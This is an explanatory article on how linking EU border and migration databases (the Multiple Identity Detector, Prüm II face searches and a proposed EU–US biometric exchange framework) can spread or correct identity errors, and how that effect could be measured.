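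The link lasts as long as both databases keep the linked records. If an EES file expires after three years and the Eurodac record after five, the link disappears with the EES file, unless another record preserves it. But each trip renews a frequent traveller's EES file, so a wrong red link could affect her for longer.

Linking also allows new uses of the data. If national law permits it, police who stop someone can take the person's fingerprints and search the repository if the person has no credible papers, the police doubt the papers, or the person refuses to cooperate. They see the person's name and passport details but not which database these came from. A tourist who gave fingerprints to enter Spain may have them searched during a street check in Austria, even if nobody suspects a crime.

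When investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, police can also find out which databases hold a record on someone. They must then request the record itself under each database's rules. The regulation calls this first answer a "very limited interference" with data protection because it contains no details. That description is fair for a tourist in the EES, but less so for someone in Eurodac, where the database's name alone suggests an asylum claim.

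Under the rules, any national authority with evidence that a red link is wrong must check the data and correct or erase the link, or notify the SIRENE bureau if a sensitive alert is involved. This could help travellers, who wouldn't have to find the office that made the mistake. But erasing a link doesn't correct the visa file that caused it, which belongs to another authority and perhaps another country. Even when a mistake involved only one database, Jojo Moyes had to deal with Portugal over a record that French officers used against her.

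Countries also differ in which authorities they make responsible for the connected systems. The regulations leave this largely to governments, so EMN (2026), the EU's network for migration research, asked them which authorities they had chosen. If a consulate, a border force and a police bureau each handle some of the links, a traveller may not know which to approach, and each authority may think that another should act.

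### The watchdogs' objections and the legislators' replies

In April 2018, while legislators were still debating the proposal, the European Data Protection Supervisor argued that connecting the databases was more a political choice than a technical one, that it would be very hard to reverse, and that a breach of the central repository could harm a great many people. It also wanted narrower conditions for police searches. In an opinion the same month, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights focused on errors. It warned that wrong data could affect people in more procedures once officials shared it, and that those people would find the results hard to rebut.

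Legislators replied that separate databases had the opposite fault. According to the regulation's recitals, authorities could not compare the databases to detect wrong, incomplete or fraudulent identity data. A visitor whose name had been mistyped might not learn of the error until an officer accused her of using a false name.

After revisions, the final law lists the situations in which police may search the repository to identify someone, and it generally excludes children under 12 from these searches. A person must review each yellow link, and no legal consequence may follow from a red link alone. People with a red link must receive a written notice, unless the notice would endanger security or an investigation.

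These safeguards answer much of the agency's objection for someone like the woman from Kosovo, who can explain herself at the desk. They do less for people whose link turned white automatically, since nobody reviews the link or tells them about it. The rule on red links is also limited, because an officer who sees one can still question the traveller for longer, doubt her answers and refuse her entry for not justifying her trip. The refusal would rest on a separate legal ground, even though the link prompted it.

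The Supervisor's objection to central storage remains largely unanswered, because no review procedure reduces the damage from a stolen database. Legislators relied on separate compartments, access controls and templates meant to be impossible to turn back into a face or fingerprint, but the repository must also hold the underlying biometric data.

### Searching another country's records

Governments can also cross-check records without storing them together. Under an EU law known as Prüm II, police are due to begin searching one another's national face databases through a central router in mid-2027, according to *Roadmap for interoperability* (2026). A search at first shows only whether a matching record exists. To see the record, police have to request it from the country that holds it.

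In such a system, each country keeps its own data, with no lasting link between the two files. Each country can correct a mistake at the source, so the next search returns the corrected version. But a country that has already copied the answer into its own records may never learn of the correction. The risk of a false positive also grows with each database searched. If police search a person's face against ten national databases, each with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false hit is about 1%.

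When a consulate sends an applicant's fingerprints abroad, it also reveals to the other government that it is interested in that person. The EU's search portal has to prevent such disclosure when it searches Interpol's data, but a government can hardly avoid it when it asks another to search for a fingerprint.

The United States wants to make such queries a condition of visa-free travel. In 2022 it announced that countries in its Visa Waiver Program, whose citizens can visit for up to 90 days without a visa, would have to sign an Enhanced Border Security Partnership. The deadline is 31 December 2026. In December 2025, *Council Decision (EU) 2025/2640* authorised talks on common rules for these partnerships.

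On 10 September 2026 the Commission proposed that the EU sign the resulting framework agreement. Cuomo (2026) describes its main terms in *EU–US*. The agreement doesn't itself start any data exchange. Each EU country would conclude its own agreement with the United States, and the data would come from national databases, so the framework doesn't give American officials access to the EES or the common identity repository. Both EU countries and the United States would be able to send queries, as Kimery (2026) notes in *EU sends US biometric border-sharing deal to Council as deadline looms*.

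Officials could exchange data automatically to identify someone during a border check or while assessing an application for a visa or travel permit. They could query a person's record if they had "reasons to believe" that the person's entry or stay might pose a serious and genuine risk to public security or public order. Both sides would have to review how long they keep the data at least once a year, let people see and correct their records, and provide remedies in court.

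How many travellers this affects will depend on how officials read the condition. On a strict reading, they need a reason to suspect someone before they search. But the agreement also describes screening as a way to determine whether a traveller is a risk, and an official could argue that nobody's risk is known until after the search. The bilateral agreements could resolve this ambiguity by requiring officials to record their reason before each query and requiring the number of queries to be published.

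The national databases can be large and include many people who have never planned a trip to the US. *Roadmap for interoperability* expects Germany to offer its federal police file, which holds nearly 8 million photographs of 5.4 million people, most of them asylum seekers or people ordered to leave. The paper also warns that US immigration enforcement could use the data.

In *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement*, Propp (2026) points out that the EU had never before agreed to give a foreign country large-scale access to Europeans' data for that country's border security. EU negotiators wanted limits on bulk collection, human oversight of automated decisions and access to American databases in return.

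Civil-liberties groups objected to earlier drafts. Statewatch's *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws* argued that one version broke EU law and would let US officials use the data for many other purposes, including to stop or arrest travellers who had criticised US policy. EDRi (2026) noted in a legal analysis that a draft leaked in May already provided for automated exchange of biometric data. The September text answers part of this criticism by limiting the purposes for which the data can be used, but it can't guarantee that US agencies will respect those limits. With Mobile Fortify, US agencies recently put border photographs to a new use.

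When the Commission published its proposal, the Council still had to approve signing the framework and the European Parliament had to give its consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026). Countries can conclude bilateral agreements under the framework only after it enters into force. Less than four months remained for all these steps before the American deadline.

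### What fingerprint exchanges have shown

The longest-running example of such queries outside Europe involves Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which cooperate on migration through the Five Country Conference. In 2009, members began sending one another the fingerprints of selected people, at first no more than a few thousand sets a year. They sent the prints without names. If a search found a match, the two governments exchanged details about the person.

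Officials promoted the scheme with the case of a man who had claimed asylum in Britain as a Somali. American fingerprint records showed that he had once travelled on an Australian passport, and Australia wanted him for rape. British records could not have revealed this, so the case is good evidence that another country's records can expose a false identity.

The match rate doesn't show how often cross-checking exposes a lie. Officials chose whose prints to send, and they concentrated on asylum seekers and others whose identity or history they had reason to check, so the rate is a poor guide to what searches of ordinary tourists would find. Some matches also reveal no lie, since an asylum seeker may have told officials about an earlier American visa. A better measure would be the share of searches in which a match confirmed by a fingerprint examiner contradicted what the person had said.

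### Counting errors corrected and errors spread

eu-LISA could begin measuring the MID's effect before it opens. During the year set aside for linking existing records, independent examiners could take a random sample of links of every colour, including white ones that no official had reviewed. They would compare the biometrics and documents again without knowing the colour. This would show how many links joined the wrong people, and whether the errors fell more often on women, twins or people with common names.

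To tell whether the MID improves the records, authorities would have to count not only the links but also how often a link led someone to correct a name, birth date or passport number in the underlying database, and how often a wrong detail from one database ended up in another. To find mistakes that nobody notices, testers could fill a copy of the system with invented travellers, put known errors in their records, and ask officials to process them. On this measure, the MID would be worth having if officials corrected many more of the planted errors than they copied.

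Complaints will be a weak substitute, because people can't complain about links they don't know about. The time it takes to correct a confirmed mistake would be more useful, especially if reported separately for cases within one country and cases involving two.

The MID's logs record the history of each link, but auditors would have to check them quickly because eu-LISA must normally erase them after a year. eu-LISA may use the logs only to monitor data protection and security. If a reviewer erased a wrong red link in March 2028, the logs might no longer show by April 2029 that the link had existed or who had seen it.
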